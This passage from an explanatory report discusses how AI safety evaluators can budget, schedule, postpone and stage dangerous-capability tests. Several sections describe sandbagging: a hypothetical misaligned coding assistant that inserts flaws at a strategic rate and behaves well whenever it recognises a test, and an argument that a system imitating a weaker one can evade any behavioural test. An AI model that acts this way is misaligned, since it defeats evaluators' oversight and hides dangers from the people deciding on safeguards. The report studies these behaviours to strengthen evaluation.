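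However, the simulation favours METR's method. Bova generated the results from the same kind of curve that the method fits, so the extrapolation was bound to have roughly the right shape. Real success rates might depart from the curve on tasks longer than any in the test. The simulation also counts only the cost of running the AI system, although people do most of the work in METR's evaluations. Bova says a fuller version should include staff budgets, research time and testing time before release.

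### Where the assumptions may fail

The 2024 paper tentatively supports putting every danger on one scale. Evaluators and safety researchers generally expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems to achieve. But even dangers within one field may not fit on a single scale. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial language models on chemistry and biology. They measured how much hazardous knowledge each model had, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get harmful answers, and how usable any such answers were.

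These measures were weakly to moderately correlated, from about 0.33 to 0.56, and Jin and colleagues chose not to combine them into one score. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, while the trend in resistance varied by family. The usability of harmful answers stayed within an 8.6-point range.

Twelve models are too few for precise correlations. Resistance also depends largely on safeguards, which evaluators try to remove when they want to measure capability. The study is therefore better evidence against ranking released products on a single scale than against ranking capabilities that way. An evaluator could give each risk area its own scale and apply the formula to each, but would then have to split its budget among them. Separate scales would also miss dangers that arise from combinations of capabilities, a problem that Bova, Di Stefano and Han leave open.

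The model also assumes that tests never overstate danger. This is a reasonable rough approximation, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating worst-case risks. But overestimates do happen, as when METR counted cheating as success in its figure of more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

False positives would be especially harmful here because the estimate is the highest level detected, and later negative results can't lower it. Suppose tests give false positives at a rate of 0.1 per level. Across the five levels above the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. Evaluators therefore have to check surprising results, which uses some of the time they were trying to save. The paper also warns that people with a tight deadline may dismiss a real warning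 as a false positive.

Test results are permanent in the model, so when a new AI system arrives, evaluators learn only from the tests for levels that it has newly reached. This may understate the value of retesting. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task and got mixed results on many of them, so a second attempt can detect an ability that the first one missed. A better scaffold could also change an old result.

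The formula also assumes that failures on different tests are independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) includes a similar calculation for harmful answers. If an AI model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 independent prompts has a 73% chance of producing none. Evaluators would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

In both cases, adding tests helps this much only if the tests are independent. A poor scaffold can make an AI system fail every test. If there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, the miss probability is at least 10% no matter how many tests the evaluator adds. The strong evaluator's figure of 1 in 22,000 would then be far too low, and the evaluator would do better to spend its next month on elicitation than on new tests.

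An AI system could also defeat many tests at once by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that evaluators might then underestimate the system's ability to cause harm. The 2024 paper lists sandbagging as a reason why sensitivity might fall at higher levels of danger. But the formula takes sensitivity as given, even though sandbagging makes it depend partly on what the system does.

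In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use an imaginary AI coding assistant to show how much this can matter. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means it aims to put security flaws into the code it writes. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if they reveal no flaws.

If a misaligned assistant inserts flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, a clean result reduces the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If the assistant chooses its rate strategically but can't distinguish tests from real use, its best choice in the simplest version of the model is about one flaw per 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. If it always recognises a test, it behaves well in every test, so more tests make no difference.

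These examples are about how an AI system chooses to behave, but Kovařík and colleagues note that sandbagging also means capability tests can establish only a lower bound. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical argument for a similar limit. An AI system that can make at least all the distinctions its evaluator can make can appear no more discerning than the evaluator. If it imitates a weaker system exactly, no test of its behaviour can expose it. The proof assumes that the system can work out the right imitation, which may be difficult in practice. If a system did manage this, the tests' sensitivity would be zero at the capability levels it was hiding, and spending more on tests at those levels would not reveal them.

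Even if none of these problems arose, an evaluator would struggle to find its own sensitivity rates. Bova, Di Stefano and Han considered Apollo Research's tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals through deception) and METR's tests of OpenAI's o1. Apollo reported how often AI systems schemed. METR reported how often o1 completed its tasks, with error margins for how much that rate might vary across other selections of similar tasks. Neither result gives the chance that the tests would detect a system at a particular level of danger.

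Without those rates, an evaluator can't use the formula to promise a developer that the miss probability is 9%. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating a result about a simple model as a result about the world. The evaluator can still compare plans. Moving sensitivity from far above the threshold to just above it shortens the lag whatever the exact rates are, provided the total stays the same and the assumptions hold. For actual forecasts, the researchers say, evaluators would usually need further experiments on how well calibrated each measure is.

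## Choosing, ordering and postponing tests under a fixed capacity

Evaluators can use decision analysis, the study of choices with uncertain outcomes, to put a value on each possible test. They can use operations research, the mathematics of planning work with limited resources, to help fit the chosen tests into the available time.

Nobody seems to have published a method that does all of this for AI evaluators. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) covers one part, deciding how many attempts to give each test scenario when testing an AI agent on a limited budget. Researchers have also studied which restaurants food inspectors should visit first. An evaluator can borrow from this work and from standard textbook methods. The points and staff-weeks in the examples that follow are invented for illustration.

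### What a test is worth

A test's value is roughly the chance that its result changes a decision, multiplied by the loss that the change would avoid. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information more strictly, as the reduction in expected loss if the decision-maker used the information as well as possible. This value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the information. It is also an upper limit on the actual benefit, since people may use a result badly.

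Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would cause a loss of 250 points. Adding the safeguards would prevent that loss but cause a separate loss of 50 points. Without a test, the developer releases the model without them, because the expected loss of 25 points is less than the 50-point loss from adding them.

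Now suppose a test detects a dangerous model half the time and never gives a false alarm. There is a 5% chance of a positive result, which would lead the developer to add safeguards and save 200 points. The test is therefore worth 5% of 200, or 10 points.

If the developer thought the chance of danger was only 1%, the same test would be worth 1 point. At 20% it would be worth 20 points, the most it can be. At 50% it would be worth nothing, because the developer would add safeguards without a test and keep them even after a negative result. The test misses half of all dangerous models, so a negative result would still leave a one-in-three chance of danger. Tests are most valuable when the developer is close to undecided about adding safeguards, and the developer may not need another test before acting on a very alarming model.

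The loss estimates can come from threat modelling, which Shah and colleagues describe. Analysts work out who might misuse a model, how they would do it and how much damage to expect. Evaluators can use this to judge which capabilities matter most.

A test's value also depends on whose decision the evaluator wants to inform. If a developer will release a model whatever the result, the test has no value for that release decision, though a government might still act on the result. METR tends to prioritize evaluations for assessing risks from autonomous AI, which fits this way of thinking, but it also tests some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. The simple formula assigns no value to these tests unless the evaluator counts the later decisions they might improve.

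### Why the top-ranked test can be the wrong choice

Once each test has a value, the obvious next step is to rank the tests by value per unit of staff time and start with the highest. Suppose a team has 12 staff-weeks and three possible tests.

| Test | Staff-weeks | Value in points | Points per staff-week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 1.17 |
| C | 6 | 6.5 | 1.08 |

The team picks A, which gains 10 points but leaves four staff-weeks, too few for either B or C. Running B and C instead would have used all 12 staff-weeks and gained 13.5 points.

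Choosing tests under a fixed capacity is a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable set of objects into a bag of limited size. The solution is to compare whole sets of tests. Three tests make eight possible sets, including the empty one, and 20 tests make about a million, which a computer can check quickly.

Ranking would work if the team could run part of a test for a proportional share of its points. It could then run A and two-thirds of B and score 14.7 points. But two-thirds of a laboratory trial may not answer the question at all. Ranking also loses little value when each test is small compared with the team's capacity, because the loss is always less than the value of the first test that doesn't fit. In this example that limit is 7 points, more than half the value of the best plan. A team with 120 staff-weeks and tests of the same size would lose a much smaller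 share.

Adding up the values assumes that the tests don't overlap. If B and C both measure cyber ability, C might be worth only 2.5 points once B's result is known. The pair would then be worth 9.5, and A would be the better choice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes a similar point about AI advice, where what matters is the joint value of the advice and what the person already knows.

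Tests can also share set-up work. Suppose A and B examine the same unreleased model, and both need the same three staff-weeks of work to arrange access and build a scaffold. Doing that work once reduces the total from 14 staff-weeks to 11, so the team can run both tests for a total of 17 points. This is a reason to test a model for several risks while the team has access to it, although other models then have to wait.

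### Release dates, specialists and surprises

A plan can fit within the total capacity and still miss a release date. Suppose the 12 staff-weeks are three people working for four weeks, so that B and C each take the whole team two weeks. If C's model comes out in two weeks and B's in four, the team can run C first and finish both on time. If both models come out in two weeks, the team can finish only one of the tests before release.

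The team can check a plan by putting its chosen tests in order of release date and adding up the time they take. If this order misses a date, every other order will also miss at least one, provided the team does one test at a time and can start any of them immediately. The team then has to drop a test, shorten one or accept a late result.

A result that arrives after a model's release may still be useful, because the developer can restrict access to the model or use the result to plan safeguards for the next one. But if the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. An evaluator can account for this when scheduling by giving a test a lower value after the release date, with a larger reduction for models whose weights will be public.

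Counting staff-weeks also treats staff as interchangeable. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) describes the problem this causes when a schedule sorts inspections by predicted risk. The risk scores depend partly on which group of inspectors is involved, so one group's inspections could all come first, leaving the other groups idle until it finished. A workable schedule must also allow for how many inspections one person can do in a day and how far they must travel.

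AI evaluators have the same problem with specialists, because a biologist can't readily take over the review of a cyber test. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a paper on dividing cases between software and people, gives each expert a separate limit for each period and notes that balancing work over a month is different from balancing it every day. An evaluation plan might need only 12 staff-weeks in a month but require four cyber specialists in the first week, when the team has two.

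Some work can't be planned. For example, a developer may bring a release forward, or a strange result may need checking. Suppose an urgent test would take four staff-weeks and be worth 20 points. If the team runs A and keeps the other four staff-weeks free, it gives up 3.5 points compared with running B and C. The reserve is worth keeping if the chance of an urgent request is above 17.5%, since 17.5% of 20 is 3.5.

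The team could instead start with B and drop C if an urgent request arrives in the first two weeks. This may be a less wasteful way to prepare, because the team loses nothing if no request comes. It doesn't work if the request comes after C has used up much of its time, or if the team has promised a developer C's result.

### Why a capacity cap needs slack

A team that plans to be busy all the time will keep people waiting, even without urgent requests. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before a test starts is ρ/(1 − ρ) test lengths, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. The average wait is one test length when the team is busy half the time, four at 80%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%.

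If the average test takes a week and a half, the wait is six weeks when the team is busy 80% of the time and more than six months when it is busy 95% of the time. The wait grows quickly because requests arrive unevenly. When several come at once, a team that is 80% busy has about one week in five to catch up, while a team that is 95% busy has one in twenty. Quiet weeks earlier in the year don't help, because the team can't test models before they arrive.

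The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that test lengths vary widely, with many short tests and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one team handles requests one at a time in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws, and that the queue has run long enough for the average wait to stabilize. If all tests took the same time, the average wait would be half as long, or two test lengths at 80% and 9.5 at 95%. If rival developers released their models together, the wait would be longer than the formula gives. At 100% or more, the queue keeps growing and there is no stable average, as in the earlier backlog example.

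If two teams are each 80% busy, sharing a queue cuts the average wait from four test lengths to about 1.8, because a request can go to whichever team is free. Specialisation and secrecy, such as the AI Security Institute's named staff lists, make it harder for AI evaluators to share a queue.

Staff can use the slack in quiet weeks to build new test tasks or improve scaffolds, as long as they can stop when a request arrives. When the team calculates how busy it is, it should count only the work it can't put off.

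Slack that is enough for a team today may not be enough next year. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) studies reviewers in fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent examination and academic publishing. Their load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes to review. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity, however much slack there is at the start.

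If capacity stays constant, a team will reach its limit in ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is capacity divided by current load and g is the load's annual growth rate. For example, a team that is 80% busy has an s of 1.25, so if its load grows by 30% a year, it will reach its limit in about ten months.

Naito favors slowing the growth of the load over adding capacity, because each doubling of capacity adds the same amount of time before a team reaches its limit. At 30% growth, that is 2.6 years. But by his formula, a busy team gains more from extra capacity at first. The team in this example would reach its limit after about 19 months instead of ten if it halved load growth to 15%, and after almost three and a half years if it doubled capacity. At these growth rates, halving load growth gains more time than doubling capacity only for a team that is less than about 45% busy.

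Naito has not fitted his theoretical model to real institutions. AI evaluators also differ from patent offices, since few developers build frontier models and an independent evaluator can turn down a request. The growth formula matters to AI evaluators if they feel obliged to test most new models, or if each evaluation takes more staff time than the last.

An overloaded team may still finish every test on time by doing each one less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the time an examiner gets for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. AI evaluators under similar pressure might cut back on elicitation and report that more models appear safe. A manager who only counted completed evaluations wouldn't notice this.

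### How long a test can wait

To postpone a test safely, an evaluator needs to know how soon a developer's models could reach the capability threshold. Suppose ability doubles every D months and the threshold is B times the last measured ability. After t months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). It reaches the threshold when this factor equals B, which takes D × log₂(B) months. The developer must test the model and prepare safeguards before then, so the longest safe wait is:

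wait = D × log₂(B) − testing time − time to prepare safeguards

A fourfold buffer is two doublings, so if ability doubles every four months, the threshold is eight months away. If testing takes half a month and safeguards take three months, the next test can wait 4.5 months. If ability instead doubles every three months, the test can wait only 2.5 months. Shortening the doubling time by a quarter cuts the wait by almost half, because testing and safeguards still take 3.5 months.

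The most detailed estimates of doubling times come from METR's time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that the time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on METR's original tasks, and every 89 days on an expanded set. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones. The table applies the formula to both figures and to the seven-month doubling time in Bova's budget simulation.

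| Doubling time | Time for ability to grow fourfold | Longest wait after 3.5 months of work |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | 14 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4.5 months |
| 109 days | 7.2 months | 3.7 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| 89 days | 5.8 months | 2.3 months |

Changing the set of tasks was enough to shorten the wait by more than a month. The 89-day estimate also dates from January 2026, and in March METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI capabilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

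METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 80 hours, or two working weeks. A fourfold buffer would begin at 20 hours, which is outside the reliable range. The developer would need longer tasks before it could use the formula with any confidence.

Progress may also have sped up since METR's January estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in its review at Anthropic that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

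Turning this into a doubling time requires a further assumption. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, goes with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Anthropic uses its own version of this index. If a similar rule holds there, scores that grow 1.9 times as fast would shorten a four-month doubling time to about 2.1 months, and the wait from 4.5 months to about three weeks. At the top of METR's range, there would not be enough time for testing and safeguards even if the developer started at once.

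Naam doubts that benchmark trends describe real work. Using company data, he estimates that AI models succeed at 80% of real research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These lengths are dozens of times shorter than the benchmark trend suggests. He also found that the length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts had predicted. He thinks part of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its rivals. If he is right, evaluators who use benchmarks to decide how long to postpone a test may run it sooner than they need to.

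But progress looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. This may be the more relevant figure for some dangers, because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

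None of these figures measures biological or cyber risk on its own. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons, so an evaluator should estimate the doubling time and the buffer separately for each risk area. Where the estimates differ, it is safer to use the shorter doubling time, because running some unnecessary tests is better than using too long a doubling time, which could leave a developer without safeguards when it needs them.

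Two other corrections can shorten the wait. If the last test found only half of the model's true ability, a fourfold buffer is really twofold. With a four-month doubling time, the wait then drops from 4.5 months to two weeks. The team also has to subtract the time the request will spend in the queue. If tests take a week and a half and the team is busy 80% of the time, a request spends an average of six weeks in the queue, which is more than half of a 2.5-month wait. At 95%, the average queue time is longer than even the 4.5-month wait, so the developer would have to request the next test before the last one had finished.

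The formula assumes smooth growth, but ability can jump when a new model arrives. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, a developer could complete about three more models during a wait of 4.5 months, and any of them might improve more than the trend predicts. The wait is therefore a maximum, and the test should happen sooner if there is a large jump. Developers set their own buffers and intervals in their written rules.

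Outside evaluators may not have the information to make this calculation. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. Other evaluators therefore have only METR's conclusions to use when planning their own schedules.

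### When the values are guesses

All these calculations depend on estimates that may be little better than guesses. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that nobody can compare the information from different evaluations with a single measure, because it has several dimensions. The results also vary with how evaluators choose their samples and design the test, and a single figure such as 10 points shows neither this variation nor the separate dimensions.

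Asking more experts has limited value. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes a method in which several experts would each rate the 1,820 items in a 65-by-28 table. Their ratings would still reflect what they believed beforehand. Leaving out weights doesn't make the result neutral, because the choice of scenarios then acts as a weighting. If a list has ten cyber scenarios and two biological ones, cyber will have five times as much influence. The method produces an order of priority but doesn't determine how to divide resources.

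An evaluator can often make a good choice without precise values. In the example with 12 staff-weeks, B and C remain the best pair unless A is worth more than 13.5 points, 35% above its estimate. The team can repeat the calculation with high and low values for each test and discuss only the values that change the plan. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, if two tests would be about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary.

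Ranking tests is harder for rare catastrophes. Suppose a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing a decision and would then avoid a loss of 50,000 points. It is worth 5 points, and if it takes six staff-weeks, it ranks below all three tests in the example. If the true chance is 1 in 2,000, it is worth 25 points and should come first. No evaluator has enough past cases to tell which probability is right, so one who guesses the lower figure might postpone the test in every period.

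One remedy is minimum coverage, where each risk area gets some testing in every period regardless of how the tests rank. If A covers biology while B and C cover cyber, running A to guarantee some biology testing lowers the total estimated value by 3.5 points. Requiring one test in each area would take at least 14 staff-weeks, two more than the team has, so the team would have to use a biology test that takes fewer staff-weeks or alternate between the two areas.

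Minimum coverage also keeps evaluators from mistaking a lack of results for evidence of safety. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* warns that a scenario tested only a few times because nothing has gone wrong in it so far is unexamined, not proven safe. Evaluators can free some of the time for extra coverage by ending tests early once they have given a clear answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this, and recommends moving the effort to rare events and the limits of what models can do. Within each risk area, evaluators must still split their effort between tracking the current trend and testing at the threshold, as *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* advises.

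### Gaps that others can predict

Developers can also learn to exploit a fixed ranking. If evaluators always postpone tests of minor updates, a developer could split a large change into several small ones or call a major release minor. It could also hold back a model until the evaluators were busy with another company's. Kovařík and colleagues see a lot of room for using game theory to study AI evaluations, and note that economists have already worked on related problems in monitoring and testing.

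Random selection makes it harder for developers to rely on gaps in testing. Suppose an evaluator randomly tests one in four of the models it would otherwise postpone. A developer that misuses the postponement rule once has a 25% chance of facing a test. After four such releases, the chance that the evaluator has tested at least one is 68%. If eight models a year qualify for postponement, this adds about two evaluations a year.

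The evaluator can also use the random tests to check whether the deferral rule is working, because they sample models that would otherwise have been skipped. This takes a long time. If eight random tests found no dangerous models, the true share of dangerous models in this group could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level, even if the tests never missed a danger.

A random test is also hard to keep secret, because the developer usually has to provide access and the evaluator needs time to set up the test. An evaluator with permanent access could choose a model shortly before release, leaving the developer little time to prepare. If the evaluator lacks such access, a developer that expects an unfavorable result can refuse the test.

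### What food inspectors gained from re-ranking

Regular re-ranking partly remedies both bad guesses and predictable gaps. The best evidence comes from restaurant inspections. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested several ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect, using data from 7,953 past inspections in Santa Clara County, California.

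The ranking used each restaurant's last inspection score and gave older scores less weight. With capacity to inspect 30% of the restaurants, it caught 49% of major violations, after 261 days on average. Inspecting every restaurant in order of time since its last inspection caught 90%, after 330 days on average.

A simpler rule, which picked every restaurant with a previous score below 90, caught more violations per inspection than the ranking. It selected 36% of the restaurants and caught 65% of the violations, but it took longer, at 312 days on average. The ranking missed about half of the violations, so its shorter average may be misleading, just as the weaker evaluator's average lag was misleading in the mathematical model of testing.

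The ranking also missed some sudden dangers. Bhat and colleagues found that it had flagged none of eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. Most had scored above 80 at their last inspection, but their condition had worsened since then, which a ranking based on old inspections could not show.

The researchers then added customer reviews. A language model looked for reports of safety problems in reviews posted since the last inspection, and a serious report moved the restaurant up the queue immediately. The system flagged seven of the eight restaurants, on average 117 days before they closed, along with three restaurants in the comparison group. The researchers then gave less weight to a single uncorroborated review, except when the report was severe or the restaurant had a poor record. This reduced the false alarms to two, and the system still flagged the same seven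 restaurants.

Eight closures are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere. Stronger evidence comes from FINDER, a system from Google and Harvard that Bhat and colleagues describe. It used web searches and location data to find restaurants whose visitors later searched for symptoms of illness. Health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago found that 52.3% of the restaurants it flagged were unsafe, compared with 22.7% of those they inspected routinely.

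AI evaluators could treat reports from users, new benchmark scores and security incidents in the same way. For example, they could end a postponement on the day they receive a credible report that a model helped someone break into a network. To save expert time, they could revise only the values that the new evidence affects. They could also require a second report before rescheduling a full evaluation, since a false alarm would waste weeks of work.

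Evaluators should be more careful about copying another of the food researchers' rules, because an AI test can miss an ability that the model already has. Bhat and colleagues excluded reviews written before the last inspection because an inspector had since checked the kitchen. An early version of their system counted some of these reviews by mistake, which made one warning appear to come 309 days before closure instead of 209. If users had shown a dangerous capability before the last AI test and the test failed to find it, their reports would be a reason to test again with better elicitation.

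## Staged and adaptive testing with fewer runs

After choosing which models to test, an evaluator can still save work by testing them in stages or adaptively. In staged testing, every model gets a low-effort test, and only models with worrying or unclear results get a more demanding one. In adaptive testing, the evaluator uses the results so far to choose the next run.

### Moving from cheap tests to demanding ones

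Carlos Mougan, Lauritz Morlock and colleagues make a legal and scientific case for staged testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026). The paper came out of workshops that the European Commission's AI Office convened. EU law requires a regulator's measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and the paper applies these conditions to tests a regulator might require of a developer.

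A test is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, tied to a specific risk and sound as a measurement. It should also detect changes in ability, which rules out a test that every model passes or every model fails.

A test is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information for less burden. The burden includes the cost of building and running the test and the disruption to the developer's business. A test is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what people learn from it. Whether it does depends on how risky the model seems, how large the developer is, and whether the developer caused its own difficulties. A tight release date that the developer chose, for example, would presumably count for less as a burden.

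Mougan and colleagues compare tests on a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each testing method is a curve, because an evaluator can put more resources into the same method by using a better scaffold or more samples. A test is on the frontier if no other test is as effective for less burden. If one test takes two weeks and another gives the same information in one, the two-week test is off the frontier and unnecessary. The regulator must then choose a point on the frontier.

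Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The evaluator could start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the sections of code that contain deliberately inserted flaws. This test takes few resources to set up and run. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but a success is only a weak sign of danger.

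If there are signs of higher risk, the evaluator moves on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work and covers more of the steps in an attack. It therefore better shows where a model fails, but it requires the evaluator to set up several connected systems. CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of flaws, tests the whole process from discovery to exploitation, and appears to take the most resources of the three. Mougan and colleagues call this a simplified case and do not measure the burden or effectiveness of any of the tests.

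An evaluator could use a similar order in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated tests, expert red-teaming (in which specialists act as attackers) and human uplift trials as the three main methods for biological and cyber misuse. Uplift trials are the most expensive, but they are not always conclusive, because their results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also starts with "scalable evaluations" and then uses "Deep Dives", such as laboratory studies, to check their results.

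Staged testing relies on the early test being easier for the model than the later ones, and human difficulty ratings may not predict this well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, the company's set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time on Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but an evaluator who saw Sol fail most of the Easy challenges and expected it to score lower on the Hard ones would have been wrong.

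Evaluators also have to replace tests as models improve. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists a top score of 83.1% on CyberGym, the most demanding test in the *Science* example. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another cyber benchmark, which leaves no room to measure further progress on that test.

### A screening example with 20 models

Suppose an evaluator has 20 models to test and two of them are dangerous, though it doesn't know which. A full evaluation takes eight staff-weeks per model and never misses a dangerous one. Testing all 20 this way would take 160 staff-weeks.

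A screening test takes one staff-week per model. It flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of the others. Screening all 20 models takes 20 staff-weeks and flags an average of 5.4, of which 1.8 are dangerous and 3.6 are harmless. Full evaluations of the flagged models take another 43 staff-weeks, for a total of about 63. This is about 60% less work than fully evaluating all 20.

The drawback of screening is a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous models, if the screening errors are independent (the chance of catching both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%). This risk may be hard to notice from individual results, because each pass looks reassuring when only about 1.4% of the models that pass are dangerous.

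The evaluator can reduce the risk by lowering the threshold for flagging a model. Suppose the lower threshold catches 99% of dangerous models but also flags half of the harmless ones. The work rises to about 108 staff-weeks, and the chance of missing a dangerous model falls to 2%. The extra 45 staff-weeks may be a good use of the time saved, depending on what other tests they would displace.

Adding more stages saves more work, but each one is another chance to miss a dangerous model. Suppose the evaluator adds an intermediate test that takes two staff-weeks and has the same error rates as the original screening test. Total work falls from 63 staff-weeks to about 50, but the chance of missing at least one dangerous model rises from 19% to 34%.

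The savings also depend on most models passing the screening test. If ordinary models improve so much that the test flags 80% of the harmless ones, the total rises to about 150 staff-weeks. Given the staff time each test takes, screening saves work only if it flags fewer than 87.5% of all models.

The most doubtful assumption is that the screening test misses each dangerous model independently, because a poor scaffold could make it miss both. If the test always caught both or missed both, the chance of missing at least one would fall from 19% to 10%, but the chance of missing both would rise from 1% to 10%.

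### Why a dangerous model might pass the screening test

Evaluators save resources on screening tests partly by limiting elicitation, so a model may fail because it ran out of time or tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI Security Institute, measured how much such limits affect results in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens on seven benchmarks. They also let models summarise earlier work when memory ran short and submit new answers after a failed attempt.

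The two cyber benchmarks were a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and a simulated 32-step attack, with up to 100 million tokens. Larger token budgets substantially improved performance in cybersecurity and several other fields. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets and solved harder tasks more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate each new generation's capabilities by more than the last.

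A screening test that worked well in 2025 could become less sensitive even if the test doesn't change. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the AI Security Institute's results for Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control network. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at both token budgets, completing an average of 0.1 steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 steps with 100 million. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget might have concluded that no model could begin the attack.

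As a check, evaluators can run a few tasks with much larger budgets and plot the score against the number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues explain that if the score is still rising at the highest budget, the test has measured only part of what the model can do. If it levels off, more tokens probably won't help with that set-up, although a different scaffold still might. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that changes in elicitation made much more difference than changes in model version on certain tasks.

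Evaluators should also consider how the developer plans to release a model when deciding how much elicitation it needs before it passes. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends elicitation testing before release when the developer will have no control afterwards, as with published weights.

Sandbagging is a harder problem, because a model that deliberately does badly on the screening test never reaches the full evaluation. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes earlier work in which models underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. Good scores on ordinary benchmarks therefore don't rule out sandbagging.

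*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which researchers measured models' scores on a general-knowledge test and then prompted the models to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this prompting. The experiment shows that models can sandbag when prompted to, but it is weaker evidence about what they do unprompted.

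Evaluators can sometimes catch crude sandbagging because the model does worse than chance. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gives about 25 correct answers. A score of 10 or lower would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so it suggests the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. A more careful model could aim for 25 and appear to be guessing. Evaluators could also give the full evaluation to a few models that pass the screening test, but a model could sandbag on that as well.

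### Using early results to choose the next run

Which runs are worth doing depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Evaluating More with Less* treats estimating an AI agent's overall success rate and finding its failures early as separate aims. Estimating the success rate requires a representative selection of tasks, while finding failures early requires concentrating on the tasks the agent seems most likely to fail.

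In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (September 2026), Priyanath Maji and Spandan Ghose Chowdhury compared ways of choosing which scenario to run next when looking for failures. They recorded 824 trials across 70 airline customer-service scenarios, such as booking and cancelling flights, with one copy of GPT-4o acting as the agent and another playing the customer. They made the comparison by replaying these trials 30 times in different orders.

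Each failure earned points according to its likely consequences. A failure was worth five points in a scenario with an irreversible action and one point in a scenario that only involved looking up information. The aim was to collect as many points as possible within a fixed number of trials.

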